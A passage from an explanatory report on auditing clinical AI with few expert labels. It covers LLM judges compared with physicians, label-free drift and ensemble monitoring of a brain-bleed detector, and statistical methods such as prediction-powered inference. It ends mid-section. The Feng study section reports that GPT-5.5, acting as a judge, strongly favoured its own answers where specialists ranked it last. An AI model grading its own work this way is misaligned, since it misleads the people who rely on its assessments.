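For the two radiologists, κ = (0.979 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A judge that passed every report would agree with the final labels 95.4% of the time, but its κ would be 0.

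For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Correlation instead measures whether the judge puts outputs in the same order as the physicians. A judge that scores every summary one point higher than the physicians do has a perfect correlation, but it would pass summaries that the physicians would fail.

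The results in Li and colleagues' review depend heavily on the measure. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in the 13 studies they compared, κ from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, and correlation from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13. One study reported 80% agreement but a κ of only 0.59. In another, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts 51%. The averages probably overstate how well the method works, since a team whose judge performed badly has less reason to publish.

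### PrecepTron: fitting a judge to a few scores

The best evidence that a small number of physician scores can calibrate a judge comes from PrecepTron, the judge that Buckley and colleagues built. They first assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of data from seven studies and some of their own unpublished scores. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to 5,250 responses from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The scores cover six tasks, but the team excluded test planning from the experiments because nearly all its scores were high.

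They started from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the model's original tables of weights alone and adds a small correction to each:

new weights = *W* + *s* × *B* × *A*

*W* is the original table, *s* is a fixed scaling factor, and *B* and *A* are two thin tables that training adjusts. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. With a width of 16, *B* and *A* together hold only 160,000. Buckley and colleagues used this width, and they suggest that adjusting so few numbers, along with a short training run, keeps the judge from memorising its small set of examples.

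Repeating the rarer scores in the training data, up to five times each, made the numbers of low, middling and high scores more equal. Without this step, κ on one task fell from 0.72 to 0.51 while raw agreement hardly changed, because the judge had drifted towards giving everything the most common scores.

The table compares judges with physicians on cases not used to train PrecepTron. Two scores agree if they differ by at most one point on the Bond scale for the two diagnosis tasks, or by at most 10% of the maximum score for the other tasks.

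| Task | Physicians with each other | Qwen3-32B before tuning | PrecepTron | Gemini 3.1 Pro, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published hard cases | 92%, κ 0.68 | 82%, κ 0.55 | 92%, κ 0.71 | 83%, κ 0.62 |
| Diagnosis, emergency patients | 88%, κ 0.66 | 87%, κ 0.68 | 91%, κ 0.60 | 86%, κ 0.73 |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67%, κ 0.92 | 46%, κ 0.62 | 61%, κ 0.80 | 68%, κ 0.80 |
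| Management decisions | 95%, κ 0.90 | 72%, κ 0.75 | 80%, κ 0.78 | 80%, κ 0.88 |
| Consultation notes | 77%, κ 0.83 | 76%, κ 0.54 | 81%, κ 0.80 | 78%, κ 0.71 |

Tuning raised raw agreement on every task. The largest gain, from 46% to 61%, was on the 19-point rubric, where the model was tuned on 93 scored responses to two cases. The test on that rubric covered 185 responses but only four cases, so it is weak evidence of how the tuned model would grade responses to other cases. Giving the untuned model scored examples in its instructions was less reliable. On the consultation notes, five examples lowered its agreement from 76% to 67%.

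By raw agreement, PrecepTron matched or beat the physicians on three of the five tasks. The comparison slightly favours the judge because, where physicians hadn't settled on a joint score, Buckley and colleagues compared it with the physicians' average, which is steadier than one physician's score. In the emergency cases, raw agreement rose from 87% to 91% with tuning but κ fell from 0.68 to 0.60, which again shows the limits of raw agreement. On the Bond scale, a judge that gave every response a 4 would count as agreeing with any physician who gave a 3, 4 or 5.

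Untuned Gemini did about as well as PrecepTron overall, with an average κ of 0.75 against 0.74. But picking an untuned judge without testing it is risky. On the 19-point rubric, the other two large commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, agreed with physicians on 28% and 30% of responses. Claude was also the harshest of the three commercial models on the published cases and the most lenient on the emergency patients, so a hospital couldn't correct its scores by adding a fixed number of points. PrecepTron's main advantage is that it roughly matches the best commercial judge but is small enough to run on one graphics processor, so patient data can stay in the hospital.

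Buckley and colleagues then used PrecepTron to rescore the responses from five published studies, excluding the cases it had trained on. It reproduced the main result of each:

- GPT-4 often listed the right diagnosis for difficult published cases.
- A chatbot's consultation notes kept the same position relative to those of attending physicians.
- GPT-4 did as well as or better than physicians with conventional resources on diagnostic reasoning.
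- GPT-4 compared similarly well on management decisions.
- In a Boston emergency department, diagnostic accuracy rose between triage and admission, and the model o1 performed on a par with internists.

This shows that a judge can replace a known panel when the aim is to compare groups. It doesn't independently confirm the five findings, because PrecepTron was trained on scores from physicians in the same studies. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that if those physicians scored too generously, PrecepTron's scores are also too high.

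A further experiment suggests that generous grading is a real problem. GPT-5 saw only the opening words of each case, and PrecepTron graded its answers. With 50 tokens (about 40 words) or fewer, GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis among ten guesses in 42% of the published cases, but put it first in only 12%. A rubric that accepts any of ten guesses therefore rewards a plausible list more than careful reasoning. PrecepTron also made at least one clear mistake. It gave a 5 to GPT-5's guesses of an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders for a 70-year-old woman who had a hole between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart.

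### Specialists and judges on real questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for LLM judges. The study used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that answers clinical questions. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In each comparison, a specialist in the relevant field saw two anonymous answers side by side and chose the better one on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. The 149 specialists made 1,156 comparisons.

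The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on the other four qualities. The company ran the survey and paid the respondents, and only 1.2% of the physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. For testing judges, however, the important question is whether they agreed with the specialists.

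The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs of answers, choosing one on each quality without scored examples or a detailed rubric. They generally ranked OpenEvidence best, as the specialists had, but they ordered the other systems differently and exaggerated the gaps between systems. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical utility, where the specialists had put it last.

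Feng and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Four systems make six pairs, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over the five qualities, τ was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Pooling the three judges into a panel gave −0.07.

The negative averages mean that GPT-5.5 and the panel put another system ahead of OpenEvidence on at least one quality. If a judge ranks the same system first as the specialists do, at least three of the six pairs are in the same order, so τ can't be below 0.

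However, τ is a coarse measure with only four systems. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it by 0.33, even if they are practically tied. The specialists' accuracy results for Claude and Gemini differed by 0.6 points, far less than the margin of error, so a judge that reversed them would be marked down for a difference that may not be real. GPT-5.5's preference for itself is harder to explain this way, because the specialists had placed it clearly last.

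### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that PrecepTron was fine-tuned on physicians' scores and Feng and colleagues' judges weren't. But this can't be the whole explanation, because untuned Gemini also agreed well with the physicians in Buckley and colleagues' tests.

The tasks probably matter more. To give a Bond score, a judge needs to know the final diagnosis and decide whether it is on the list. Choosing the more useful of two answers about treatment depends much more on taste, and the specialists often disagreed with each other too. When two of them rated the same pair of answers, their weighted κ was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for ease of verification, compared with 0.66 to 0.92 for the physicians in the PrecepTron study. Fixed rubrics may also explain why Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in the four tasks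 where they looked for it, since they give a judge less opportunity to favor its own style.

A judge can also score individual answers well but rank strong systems incorrectly. Suppose physicians would give two summarisers average scores of 4.1 and 4.0, and a judge adds 0.3 points to the second for its writing style. Nearly all of the judge's scores may still be within one point of the physicians', but it will put the wrong summariser first. A panel of judges helps only if its members have different biases. On the 19-point rubric, averaging three commercial models gave 44% agreement, compared with 68% for Gemini alone.

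Feng and colleagues chose comparisons over rubrics because anyone writing a rubric has to assume in advance what makes an answer good. They cite earlier research that found comparisons more accurate in fields that require a lot of expertise, but their own study didn't test the two methods against each other. They also contrast their findings with a study in which 12 physicians at one institution scored each answer separately and rated general-purpose models above specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. The two studies also used different questions and physicians, so the scoring method may not explain the difference in results.

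Rubrics have an advantage over preferences between two summaries for audits, though, because a rubric can set a minimum standard, such as mentioning a drug allergy. HealthBench, a prominent example that Arora and colleagues released in 2025, contains health questions and physician-written criteria for grading the answers. Feng and colleagues had specialists compare answers to 187 of its questions. OpenEvidence came first again, but its win difference on accuracy was 14.1 points instead of 24.7. The specialists weren't using HealthBench's criteria, so this result supports the ranking of the systems but doesn't test whether a language model applies the criteria as a physician would.

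### Checking what is on the page

Language models grade best when the text contains everything they need. Wang and colleagues gave language models radiology reports and asked them to find errors that a reader could spot without the images, such as a fracture on the right in one paragraph and on the left in the next. After a trial on 10,000 reports, they chose a version of Qwen3 and ran it on all 95,582 reports. Two senior radiologists had found errors in 4.6% of the reports. The model flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged did contain errors.

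If the model did as well at the hospital with 50,000 head CT scans, it would flag about 2,500 reports. A radiologist who spent a minute on each would need 42 hours, compared with more than 800 hours to proofread all 50,000. The model would cost less than $200 a year at the prices Wang and colleagues estimated.

The model was better at finding wrong words, units and sides of the body than at finding contradictions between a report's findings and its conclusion. A quarter of the contradictions it flagged were false alarms. Its balanced accuracy (its accuracy averaged across the error categories and error-free reports) was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at a second. Both hospitals belong to the same university and all the reports were in Chinese, so its performance elsewhere is uncertain.

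Wang and colleagues also compared the model with three radiologists on 300 faulty reports. The model assigned 96% of the errors to the right category, compared with 45% to 67% for the radiologists. The comparison favored the model because every report contained an error, so false alarms on good reports couldn't count against it, and because the radiologists worked without the images they would normally consult. The model didn't see the images either, so it could not find a bleed that the original report had missed.

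A language model judge is much less reliable when the evidence it needs is outside the text it is grading. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate how easily a clinician could verify AI-written advice on rare nerve and muscle diseases. Of the three AI systems that wrote the advice, one supplied genuine, relevant references and two supplied no usable ones, but the judges gave them all almost the same marks, between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5. The researchers then gave the judges a report from a program that had looked up every reference. The system with genuine references kept its 4.6, and the other two fell to about 1.4.

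This failure is fixable because a program can look up references without using expert time. The judges' poor assessment of safety and completeness is harder to fix. On 72 outputs that two neurologists had also scored, the correlation between the judges' scores and the neurologists' was 0.27 for safety and 0.12 for completeness, even when the judges had the report on the references. The judges were older models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku), and current ones may do better. But two senior neurologists didn't agree with each other about safety on a smaller set of cases, and a better model can't learn a standard that the experts don't share.

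### Which tasks to give a judge

The evidence supports using judges to check reports for internal errors, and to score answers against a rubric when the right answer is known and local physicians have tested the judge. Li and colleagues found the same pattern across the field, with agreement of 89% in a study that checked separate factual statements in hospital summaries and 73% in one that rated mental-health counselling. Judges can also reasonably screen large numbers of outputs and send the worst to a physician. The evidence doesn't support using an untuned judge to rank systems of similar quality, or using any judge as the only check on whether advice is safe and complete.

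AI-written discharge summaries fall between these groups. A judge with access to the full patient record could check each statement against it, but finding an omission requires deciding which facts were important enough to include. Li and colleagues cite work in which judges were poor at detecting invented facts in clinical summaries and sometimes agreed with experts' scores less than a simple measure of text similarity did. A hospital should test its judge separately on missing and invented facts, because a single quality score could hide a failure on either.

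Setting up the test would use much of the year's expert time. If two clinicians each score 100 summaries at 20 minutes per summary, they need 67 of the 100 hours. The remaining 33 hours would be enough for one clinician to score each of another 100 summaries, chosen at random from routine work. The hospital could use these scores to correct for the judge's bias when estimating the overall error rate.

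The random summaries also show how the judge performs on ordinary output, which the first 100 can't do if half of them are deliberately poor. Suppose the judge catches 90% of summaries with a serious error and wrongly flags 10% of the others. When half the summaries have a serious error, 90% of its flags are correct. In routine work, where perhaps 5% do, only 32% of its flags are correct (0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095)), and clinicians would spend about two-thirds of their follow-up time on summaries with no serious error.

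## Detecting trouble without labels

Label-free monitoring uses only the scan and the detector's output, both available as soon as the detector runs. Software can therefore check all 50,000 scans as they arrive, and experts need to look only when something seems wrong. By contrast, a hospital needs physicians' scores before it can rely on a language-model judge, and it can get a label from a radiology report only after a radiologist has read the scan.

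The best argument for this approach is speed. Suppose a new scanner produces a third of a hospital's images, and the bleed detector makes errors on them. An audit of 1,000 random scans a year covers about 19 a week. Six of those would come from the new scanner, and probably none of the six would show a bleed. Monitoring software would process about 320 of the new scanner's images in the same week. Monitoring might also have helped with the mortality algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania. The final labels took months to arrive, but a count of the algorithm's outputs would have shown much sooner that it was marking fewer visits as high-risk.

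### Five models that reread every scan

The Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM), developed at Stanford, works like a panel of specialists giving second opinions on each scan. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested it on brain-bleed detectors in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. EMM doesn't need access to a detector's inner workings, which vendors usually keep secret.

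1. **Train.** Developers train five neural networks of different designs to answer the same question as the detector: is there a bleed? The Stanford team used 18,370 labelled head CT scans from a public collection.
2. **Read.** Each network reads every new scan alongside the detector and gives its own yes or no.
3. **Compare.** Software counts how many of the five agree with the detector.
4. **Sort.** Preset thresholds turn the count into advice for the radiologist.

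The team set the thresholds using radiologists' advice and the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement:

| Detector's answer | More confidence | No change | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

The main test used 2,919 scans from Stanford and an FDA-cleared detector. The paper's counts imply that the detector missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, or 40%. At least one of the five networks disagreed with the detector on 415 of those misses, but also on 697 scans that it had correctly called clear. At the same rates, a hospital with 50,000 scans and 2,500 bleeds that followed up every disagreement would have to review more than 20,000 normal scans. The threshold for "no bleed" answers is therefore much stricter, requiring all five networks to disagree before the radiologist sees a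 warning.

Fang and colleagues weighed the improvement in accuracy against the rate of false alarms, meaning warnings about correct answers. They assumed that radiologists would always read a flagged scan correctly. When 5% of scans showed a bleed, warnings on "bleed" answers raised the accuracy of those answers by 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. Warnings on "no bleed" answers raised accuracy by only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. The researchers concluded that warnings on "no bleed" answers were not worthwhile at that prevalence.

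That conclusion seems too pessimistic for an auditor. The false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans, judging by how they change with prevalence. If so, the hospital with 50,000 scans would get about 890 warnings a year on "no bleed" answers, of which about 700 would be false alarms and 190 would be missed bleeds. That is about one missed bleed in every five warnings, compared with one in every 46 scans that the detector passed as clear. One radiologist could reread the 890 flagged scans in 45 hours.

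However, the detector would miss about 1,010 bleeds a year in total, so more than 800 would carry no warning. In about 220 of these, all five networks would agree with the detector, and the system would advise the radiologist to be more confident in a wrong answer. Fang and colleagues recognise this danger. The scans that the detector and all five networks got wrong mostly showed very subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed.

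The EMM also needs expert labels for its training set, but once trained, it can monitor any number of scans. The 2025 paper found that the benefit of more training data began to level off after about 10,000 scans. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy brief (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), puts that point at roughly a quarter of the dataset, or 4,600 scans. Either number is far more than the example hospital could label in a year. The brief also reports that the EMM performed differently across gender, age and racial groups.

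### Comparing new data with old

A hospital can also monitor the data as a whole. Input-drift tests compare a batch of recent cases with an earlier batch, one feature at a time. For a scan, a feature might be the average brightness. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_old(*x*) − F_new(*x*)|

F(*x*) is the share of cases with a value of *x* or less. If 30% of last year's scans and 45% of this month's fall below some level of brightness, D is at least 0.15.

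Whether a gap of 0.15 is meaningful depends on the number of cases and the number of features. Testing many features will turn up a few differences by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With 34 features and an overall error rate of 5%, the accepted rate for each feature is 0.15%. Two batches of 50 cases would then need a gap of about 0.38, while two batches of 500 would need only 0.12.

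Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm tried this test in *AEGIS*, using intensive-care data from two hospitals. They defined a drift score as the share of 34 features that had changed significantly, and counted a score of 0.30 or more as drift. They took their reference data from Hospital A. For each batch size, they then drew 100 batches from other patients at Hospital A and 100 from Hospital B.

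| Patients in batch | Average score, Hospital B | Hospital B batches detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% |

The test raised no false alarms on the batches from Hospital A. But the difference between the hospitals was the same in every row, and the score rose with batch size only because larger batches make small changes easier to detect. A threshold of 0.30 is therefore of little use unless the hospital also fixes the batch size. With batches of 100, the scores separated the two hospitals perfectly, so a lower threshold would have worked at that size.

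Testing features separately can also miss a change in how they relate to one another. Heart rates and blood pressures might each have the same distribution as before, while patients with a fast heart rate now tend to have low blood pressure. Afdideh and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled cases

A drift test shows that the data have changed, but not whether the detector has become less accurate. Some methods are designed to estimate accuracy directly. If a detector's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate can be estimated from them. For example, among 1,000 scans that it scored at 0.02 and passed as clear, about 20 should show a bleed.

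Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a more elaborate method called SUDO in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*. It takes a group of new cases with similar scores, such as all the scans that the detector scored between 0.4 and 0.5, and tries out both possible labels:

1. Call every scan in the group a bleed, and train a small classifier to separate them from older scans that experts labelled as normal.
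2. Call the same scans normal, and train another classifier to separate them from older scans that experts labelled as bleeds.
3. Test both classifiers on a further set of older, labelled scans.

If the first classifier does better, the group probably contains mostly bleeds. SUDO is the difference between the two classifiers' scores, so AUCs of 0.85 and 0.60 would give a SUDO of 0.25. Kiyasseh and colleagues tried the method on skin images, tissue slides and clinical notes, and used it to find unreliable predictions and to choose between models.

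SUDO requires no new labels, but it does require old ones and a score for each case. The FDA-cleared detector in the EMM study gives only a yes or no, so a hospital using it would have no scores to sort into groups. Fang and colleagues designed the EMM for such products.

Yes-or-no answers can still provide an estimate of how common bleeds are. The example hospital's detector catches 90% of bleeds and flags 4% of normal scans. If π is the share of scans that show a bleed,

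share flagged = 0.90π + 0.04(1 − π)

At π = 5%, the detector flags 8.3% of scans. If that rises to 10.9%, solving the equation gives π = 8%, which could mean that the hospital is treating more trauma patients. But the detector would also flag 10.9% if bleeds were as common as before and its false-alarm rate had risen from 4% to 6.7%. The equation gives the right answer only if the detector's error rates haven't changed, which is what an auditor is trying to check.

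### Turning a signal into a decision

The drift score is one part of AEGIS, a system of preset rules for deciding whether to release an updated model. AEGIS tests each update on a fixed set of labelled cases that developers never use for training. It also checks incoming data for drift, then goes down the table and makes the first decision whose condition is met. Afdideh and colleagues used these thresholds for a model that predicts sepsis, and describe them as illustrative.

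| Decision on the update | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70, or a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm monitors the model already in use. It goes off if the drift score, which needs no labels, exceeds 0.90, or if the model performs badly on newly labelled cases. A hospital can therefore learn that an update is unsafe and that the current model also has a problem.

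Afdideh and colleagues ran AEGIS through 11 rounds of retraining on the sepsis data, and designed the last five to trigger particular decisions. In one round they added patients from the second hospital. The drift score reached 0.41 and AEGIS gave the update conditional approval, although the model's sensitivity had risen from 0.75 to 0.81 (its specificity fell from 0.93 to 0.88). In the next round the incoming data were ordinary and the drift score was 0, but training on the mixed data had lowered the new model's sensitivity to 0.70. AEGIS sent that update for clinical review because of its results on the labelled cases.

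Preset rules are easy to audit, but they can have odd consequences. A drift score of 0.80 is too high for conditional approval and too low for the alarm, so an update that passed the other checks would be approved without any warning. A fixed test set can also block an update that suits a hospital's current patients. In a second test, on brain-tumour scans, AEGIS rejected the last five updates because they did worse on a fixed set of post-treatment scans, even though the models were doing better on the incoming scans, which by then came from patients who had not yet had surgery.

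The study was a simulation on past data, and Afdideh and colleagues didn't measure how much staff time AEGIS would take.

### Two hospitals with identical data

Label-free methods can't distinguish two hospitals where the scans and the model's outputs are the same but the correct diagnoses differ, and more unlabeled data doesn't help. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 head CT scans, and the two sets are identical pixel for pixel. At both hospitals, the detector flags 60 obvious bleeds and passes 40 scans that show a faint bright speck. The specks are harmless calcium deposits at Hospital A but small bleeds at Hospital B, which treats more injured patients.

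The detector's sensitivity is 100% (60 of 60) at Hospital A and 60% (60 of 100) at Hospital B. A drift test comparing the hospitals would find no difference. The EMM's five networks would receive the same pixels and produce the same outputs, and SUDO would produce the same result from the same previously collected labels. Any method that uses only the scans and the outputs must give both hospitals the same estimate of sensitivity, and even an estimate of 80% would be wrong by 20 points at each.

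Concept drift, such as the neurosurgeons' decision to count tiny bleeds, creates the same problem at a single hospital over time.

Label-free methods therefore have to assume something about the diagnoses. SUDO and calibrated probabilities assume that a scan with a given appearance is as likely to show a bleed as it was when experts labelled the old data. The calculation from the share of scans flagged assumes that bleeds and normal scans still look the same and only their proportions have changed. The EMM assumes that its networks make different mistakes from the detector. A hospital can't confirm any of these assumptions without labelling some new cases.

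### Using an alarm to decide when to buy labels

Supporters of label-free monitoring can accept this limit and still argue that an alarm doesn't have to measure accuracy, only show when labels are worth paying for. Many real problems leave traces in the data, including new scanners and the missing blood tests in Pennsylvania. An alarm can also help experts choose which cases to label. If the drift score rises only for images from the new scanner, radiologists can label a random sample of those instead of sampling the whole hospital.

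This is a good defence as long as false alarms are rare. The hospital takes about 4,200 head CT scans a month. With batches that large and 34 features, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect a gap of about 0.04, which may have no effect on the detector. If each alarm led to 20 hours of expert labelling, five harmless changes would use up the year's 100 hours. The hospital should set its threshold by the size of the change as well as its statistical significance, and should check past alarms to see how often the detector had become worse.

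It also needs labels from months without an alarm, since a change like the neurosurgeons' new definition would never trigger one. It could reserve 60 hours for alarms and spend the other 40 on double readings of 400 random scans spread over the year. Only about 20 of those scans would show a bleed.

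## Combining small expert samples with cheap labels

With the right statistical methods, a hospital that can afford only a few hundred expert labels a year can calculate how often a sample of that size will give a misleading result. It can also combine the sample with thousands of cheap labels without their bias carrying over into its estimates.

Suppose a hospital's AI writes 20,000 discharge summaries a year, and an LLM judge flags 8% of them (1,600) as containing a serious error. The hospital wants to know what share actually contain one. It has 100 hours of expert time, enough to check 300 summaries at 20 minutes each.

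### Alarms with known error rates

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor clinical AI with statistical tests whose error rates they know in advance. An informal audit gives no rule for telling a real decline from random variation in the sample. If the hospital chooses the test and its false-alarm rate beforehand, another team can repeat the analysis and a regulator can inspect it. Dolin and colleagues accept that some expert labels are necessary and look for tests that need few of them.

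They propose two tests of a performance measure M, such as accuracy:

- *Performance deviation*, the test for harm described earlier: the alarm goes off if the labels show that M(before) − M(after) > τ_deg, the tolerated fall.
- *Specification threshold*: the alarm goes off if the labels show that M(after) < τ_spec, where τ_spec is a fixed minimum.

Both tests assume that performance is acceptable and raise an alarm only on strong evidence against it. Dolin and colleagues wrote about predictive models, such as detectors and risk scores, and left language models to later work. But the arithmetic is the same for any output that an expert can mark right or wrong.

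Suppose the hospital requires at least 95% of its discharge summaries to be free of serious errors. If the AI just meets that standard, a random sample of 300 should contain about 15 faulty summaries, but it could easily contain 18 or 20 by chance. Setting the alarm to go off at 22 or more faulty summaries keeps the chance of a false alarm just under 5%. If the true error rate has risen to 8%, the same rule misses the problem about 30% of the time. Labeling 550 summaries and setting the alarm at 37 reduces that chance to about 12%.

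The deviation test needs a larger fall to set off the alarm, because the earlier measurement is uncertain too. If 95% of summaries were sound in an earlier sample of 300 and the hospital tolerates a fall of two points, the measured fall has to exceed about 5.6 points. However, a test against a fixed floor of 95% can't detect an AI's fall from 99% to 96%.

Repeated testing also increases the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs a test every month with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if nothing changes. Spreading 300 labels over the year also leaves only 25 a month. An alarm set to go off at four or more faulty summaries would have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, but it would detect a rise in the fault rate to 8% only 14% of the time. Dolin and colleagues briefly discuss procedures, such as SAFFRON and e-BH, that control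 false alarms across many monitors. Even with these procedures, 25 labels a month are too few to detect such a rise reliably.

The same paper considers three rival approaches:

- *Continual learning* updates the model as new data arrive, so it can adapt quickly. It needs frequent labels, makes it hard to keep track of which version was in use, and can learn from random fluctuations.
- *Bayesian change-point detection* calculates the probability that the data changed at a given time. It depends on prior probabilities that hospitals rarely have good grounds for choosing, and it doesn't show which patients the change affects.
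- *Conformal monitoring* looks for recent cases that don't fit with earlier ones. Its guarantee assumes that the order of the cases doesn't matter, but hospital cases are related through time, site and treatment.

These are fair criticisms, but some also apply to the tests that Dolin and colleagues prefer. Their tests assume that cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, which may not hold for related hospital cases. Testing performance also requires labels. The better argument for testing is that a hospital can combine it with the other methods. For example, a model that updates itself every week still needs an independent check that the latest version is safe. The paper sets out a position and open problems but doesn't compare the approaches experimentally.

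### Choosing cases without biasing the result

Experts who check summaries at random spend most of their time on sound ones. If 6% of the hospital's summaries contain a serious error, a random sample of 300 will include only about 18 of them. Experts would find many more by concentrating on the summaries that the judge flagged, but a simple count would then exaggerate the error rate. *Active Testing* (2021) describes this bias as far more harmful in testing than in training.

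Suppose 1,100 of the 1,600 flagged summaries and 100 of the 18,400 that the judge passed contain a serious error. The true error rate is 1,200 / 20,000, or 6%. Experts check 150 summaries chosen at random from each group and find 103 errors among the flagged ones and one among the passed ones. The raw error rate in the experts' sample is 104 / 300, or 35%, almost six times the true rate.

The remedy is to weight each checked case by the inverse of its chance of selection. A flagged summary had a chance of 150 / 1,600, so it counts as 10.7 summaries. An unflagged one had a chance of 150 / 18,400, so it counts as 122.7. The estimate becomes

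(103 × 10.7 + 1 × 122.7) / 20,000 = 6.1%

This works because a case with a one-in-ten chance of selection appears in a tenth of the samples the hospital might have drawn and counts ten times whenever it appears, so on average it counts once, as it should.

The hospital has to know each case's chance of selection, and no case can have a chance of zero. Many of the active-learning rules described earlier take only the highest-scoring cases, and weighting can't make up for the cases they leave out. A hospital that wants to use the same labels to measure errors has to build some randomness into the choice. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) discusses an algorithm that does this by selecting cases at random with unequal chances. Because the algorithm sets those chances itself, it can calculate the exact correction.

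The weights also make the estimate more variable. In the example, each additional error that experts find among the unflagged summaries raises the estimate by 0.6 points. Choosing well which summaries to label can more than offset this, and *Active Testing* reports much more precise estimates than random sampling with the same number of labels.

Errors concentrated in one group of patients may not show up in an average. To detect them, Dolin and colleagues suggest comparing the joint pattern of patients' characteristics and the AI's mistakes before and after deployment. This comparison is a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of cases could have come from the same distribution.

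Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A label-efficient two-sample test*, developed a version for cases whose characteristics are easy to measure but whose group is expensive to establish. A hospital knows every patient's age, ward and length of stay, for example, but only an expert can say whether a summary is sound or faulty. The test has three stages:

1. Experts label a random set of cases, and a classifier learns to predict which group a case belongs to.
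2. The classifier helps select further cases from both groups for experts to label.
3. The Friedman–Rafsky test joins all the labelled cases into one network, using the shortest possible total length of links between similar cases. If few links connect a sound summary with a faulty one, the errors are concentrated among particular kinds of patient.

In experiments on several datasets, the method kept false alarms under control and missed fewer real differences than random selection or selection by the classifier's certainty. The test can show that errors are concentrated somewhere, but it doesn't estimate how many there are. Li, Dasarathy and Berisha, who worked on the method, also co-wrote the position paper with Dolin that recommends this line of research.

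### Correcting the judge with a random sample

If the hospital reported only the judge's 8%, based on its labels for all 20,000 summaries, the 95% confidence interval would be narrow, from 7.6% to 8.4%, but would exclude the true answer of 6%. More summaries would make the interval narrower without moving it closer to 6%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of expert labels to remove this bias. In any set of cases,

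average expert label = average machine label + average of (expert label − machine label)

because the machine labels cancel. The hospital can calculate the average machine label over all its summaries without any expert. It needs experts only for the gap between their labels and the machine's, which it can estimate from a random sample. The PPI estimate is therefore

(1/N) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)

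where *f* is the machine's label, *y* is the expert's, and both are 1 for a faulty summary and 0 for a sound one. The first sum covers all N summaries and the second covers the n that experts checked. If the sample is random, the gap in the sample equals the overall gap on average, however biased the judge is.

Experts check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find that the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% and missed a serious error in 0.5%. The judge therefore overstates the error rate by two percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 8% − 2.5% + 0.5% = 6%.

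Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate as

σ_f² / N + σ_gap² / n

The machine labels have a variance of 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The gap is −1 for a false flag, +1 for a missed error and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.03 − 0.02² = 0.0296. The standard error is

√(0.0736 / 20,000 + 0.0296 / 300) = 0.010

or 1.0 percentage point. With the 300 expert labels alone, it would be √(0.06 × 0.94 / 300), or 1.4 points. PPI narrows the 95% confidence interval from 3.3–8.7% to 4.0–8.0%. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 550 expert labels, or 183 hours instead of 100.

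The gain depends on how often the judge is wrong. If it wrongly flags 4% of summaries and misses errors in 2%, it still flags 8% and overstates the error rate by two points, but it is now wrong on 6% of summaries. The standard error rises to 1.4 points and the gain disappears. Because only 6% of the summaries contain errors, a judge that passed every summary would be right just as often.

A tuned version of PPI can still get something from this judge. It starts with the experts' results and uses the machine labels to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

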